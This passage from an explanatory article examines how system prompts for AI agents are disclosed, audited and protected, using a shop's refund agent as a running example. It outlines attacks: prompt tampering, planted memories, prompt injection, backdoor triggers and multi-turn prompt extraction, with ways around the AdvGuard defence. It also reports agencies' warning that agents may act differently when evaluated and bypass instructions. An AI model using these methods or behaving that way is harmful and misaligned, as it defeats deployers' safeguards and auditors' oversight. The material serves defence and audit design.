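The law firm Wiley's alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, adds that the clause covers agents as well as chatbots. If compliance depends on how the buyer configures the model, the contractor must provide the guidance, documentation and technical means needed to comply. Neither account mentions a duty to disclose system prompts. The clause is a deviation from GSA's existing rules, and formal rulemaking will follow.

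A contractor must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the outputs worse. An edit to a system prompt would qualify if it had one of these effects, but somebody would first have to notice the effect. The seven-day deadline is also much longer than the 16 hours for which Grok used its retired instructions.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for model providers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those that could pose systemic risks. According to Neumann and colleagues, a provider has to write a specification that states the model's intended principles, their order of priority, the topics it refuses and its system prompt. The model's evaluators receive this specification.

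British and Singaporean guidance is less formal. In its *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, the UK government tells public-sector teams to document their system prompts, models and data. Singapore's draft *Starter Kit for Safety Testing of LLM-Based Applications*, from June 2025, proposes tests of how a system prompt affects an application's behaviour, such as whether it discloses data or blocks too much. The table's entries for the last three policies follow Neumann and colleagues' account.

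| Policy | Who receives the system prompt | Whether anyone tests behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 | The buyer, if the vendor chooses to disclose it | The vendor may submit evaluations instead |
| OMB memorandum | The buyer, if it asks | The buyer may ask for the vendor's results |
| GSA contract clause | No duty to disclose it reported | The government may run its own tests |
| EU Code of Practice | The model's evaluators | Yes, as part of the model's evaluation |
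| UK ethics framework | The project team documents it | Operators should understand how the system works in different situations |
| Singapore's draft starter kit | No duty to disclose it reported | Yes, including the prompt's effects |

The EU Code links a prompt's text to testing most directly, but it does not require providers to log changes to a prompt or to repeat an evaluation after one. It also does not cover instructions that deployers add, such as the shop's refund rule. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has planned something closer to a log for a trial of language models that assess bids. It intends to use change controls for its prompts, models and data so that others can reproduce the results.

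### Four premises an auditor needs

Reading a prompt is a better way to expose a bad instruction than to confirm that a good one works. The line that told Grok to ignore certain critical sources showed what somebody wanted, so users could object to it without running an experiment. An auditor can conclude from the shop's prompt that its agent respects the $100 limit only if four premises hold, and an attacker can make each of them false.

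| Premise | What can defeat it | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosed text is the text in force | Tampering with the prompt or the chat template | Version logs, and hashes computed whenever the prompt loads |
| The rule reaches the model every time | Displacement from search results, or a summary that omits it | Records of the assembled context |
| Nothing outranks the rule | A planted memory or a stranger's text with the wrong role label | Records of the context that show the source and role of each part |
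| The model follows the rule | Prompt injection, false facts or a hidden trigger in the weights | Adaptive tests of the deployed system |

Disclosure alone supports none of these premises. It provides the text to which they apply.

The shop's version log can show which prompt its staff had approved on a given day, but not whether the software sent that prompt to the model. Neumann and colleagues found warnings in the literature that frequent revisions make it hard to work out later which version was active at a given moment. The shop can solve this by recording the prompt's hash with every conversation, so an auditor can match each one to an approved version.

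Records of the context can show that a rule was missing, but only if the auditor checks enough of them. If the rule is missing from a share x of conversations, the chance that n randomly chosen records all contain it is (1 − x)ⁿ, which is about 5% for n = 300 and x = 1%. An auditor who finds the rule in all 300 can therefore be fairly confident that it is missing from less than 1% of conversations. At 2,000 complaints a day, the rule could still be missing from almost 20 of them, and an attacker needs only one. Software can search every record for the exact text of the rule, which is a much better check than a sample.

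These records contain customers' complaints and personal details, so the shop has to restrict who can read them. The shop also cannot record text it never receives, so if the model's provider inserts its own system message, the records may omit the most authoritative text in the context. An auditor would have to get that text from the provider, and a reseller might be unable to help.

Tests support the last premise only for the combination of prompt, model and software tested. Neumann and colleagues conclude that the effects of a prompt do not transfer reliably between models. If the provider replaces the model, the old results no longer show how the shop's agent will behave, even if the prompt is unchanged. Testers also have to adapt their attacks to each defence, because fixed attacks made many weak defences look strong.

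A calculation with invented figures shows how little disclosure can contribute. Suppose that the disclosed text is out of date in 0.1% of conversations, the rule fails to reach the model in 1%, something outranks it in 0.5%, and the model disobeys it in 2%. All four premises then hold in at least

1 − (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.02) = 96.4%

of conversations. Perfect proof that the disclosed text was in force would raise this minimum to only 96.5%. The figures also describe ordinary traffic. An attacker deliberately creates the conversations in which a premise fails, so the rate under attack could be far worse.

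The four premises are sufficient for good behaviour but not necessary. If the payment service rejects unapproved refunds above $100, the limit holds even when all four are false. The auditor can then inspect the payment service's code, settings and access controls, and search its records for unapproved refunds above $100. These checks are more direct than inspecting the prompt, and they produce evidence about money the shop has paid. The prompt still matters for conduct that no such system controls, such as the agent's advice about a damaged coffee machine.

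### What six security agencies ask of deployers

Much of this evidence appears in official advice on agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation and "may even bypass system-level instructions to achieve their objectives".

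Their recommendations include measures that bear on each premise:

- To keep the approved text in force, deployers should apply cryptographic integrity checks to an agent's task definitions and constraints, compare its active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts, and be able to restore an earlier version.
- To reconstruct what reached the model, they should log which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.
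- To settle conflicts between sources, they should arrange the context in a clear instruction hierarchy.
- To find out whether an agent obeys, they should have testers attack it and should regularly assess whether it can get around its safeguards.

The retrieval log is useful but incomplete. It would show that the shop's agent received a note about packaging, but an auditor would need to know the rulebook to realise that the refund limit should have been there too.

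In addition to these measures, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to have only the privileges their tasks require, and ordinary software to enforce hard limits. They say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. They also say that agents should not have write access to their own logs, because an attacker who controls an agent could use that access to remove evidence.

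In one of the agencies' examples, which resembles the shop, an agent that handles support tickets checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises a scheduling component can use the agent's old permissions to reach sensitive account functions, and can move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't involve the system prompt, so an auditor who read only the prompt would miss the flaw. The agencies recommend checking authorisation for each request.

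The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would probably rule out the shop's agent, which reads customers' records and pays out money. The advice is not binding, and few businesses are likely to follow it that strictly. The agencies admit that the evidence they ask for is hard to produce. Complete logs are large and repetitive, and current evaluation methods can give different results after a small change in wording.

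### Publishing prompts or keeping them secret

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders notice a bad instruction or an unexplained change, as Grok's users did in February 2025. It also helps attackers tailor their text to it. If the shop's published prompt explains how the agent recognises an approval from Finance, a customer can write a more convincing forgery. Companies give other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their work from competitors.

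An attacker can often get the text anyway through prompt extraction, which means reconstructing a hidden system prompt from the model's answers. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes how the methods have developed. Early attackers wrote their requests by hand. Later researchers prepared queries on substitute models and transferred them to the target, or trained a model to extract prompts. Others spread the attempt over several turns so no single question looks suspicious. Neumann and colleagues found repeated reports of high success rates across methods and models, although some defensive prompts had reduced leakage in tests.

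Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a defence against attacks that take several questions. It screens users' queries before they reach the model. A classifier first scores each query on its own. AdvGuard then links similar queries from the same session and picks out groups with unusually high similarity. Finally, a second classifier checks whether the pattern of links in a group looks more like extraction or ordinary follow-up questions.

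AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attacks in traffic that mixed four kinds of attack with honest queries, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the honest queries. Nayan and colleagues also tested it against two attack programs that revised their queries based on the answers. Leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, was at most 0.01 for exact matches with the prompt and 0.09 for substring matches.

These are strong results, but they leave an attacker several options. Nayan and colleagues excluded attackers who divide their questions among several accounts, and attacks that arrive through documents or tools. They also caution that lower measured leakage does not prove that a prompt stayed confidential. A customer of the shop may not need the prompt's exact words, and could work out the refund limit without asking about the prompt, by requesting refunds of $90, $110 and $150.

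Secrecy therefore works best at keeping the prompt from ordinary customers, journalists and researchers, who mostly won't try to extract it. The determined fraudsters it is meant to stop may still get the text or its substance. Secrecy does make an attack harder, and repeated attempts give the shop a chance to notice and block the account. But the shop should write its prompt on the assumption that attackers will read it. The prompt should never contain passwords or access keys, and signals that the shop uses to detect fraud are safer in separate software whose contents the model does not receive.

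Once those are removed, publishing the refund rule does little harm if the payment service enforces it, since a customer who knows the limit still cannot exceed it. The case for secrecy is stronger where only the prompt prevents an attacker from causing a serious loss, but the prompt is a weak defence there whether or not the deployer publishes it.

Confidential disclosure to auditors, as in the EU Code, is a compromise. Outsiders can't examine the prompt, but they can get some assurance that nobody has rewritten it for the inspection. When each version comes into force, the shop could hash it together with a long random string and publish the hash. The string prevents anyone from testing guesses about the wording. Later the shop would give the auditor the prompt and the string, and the auditor would recompute the hash. A match shows that the shop already had this text when it published the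 hash. The auditor still has to compare the text with the recorded contexts to establish that the agent used it.
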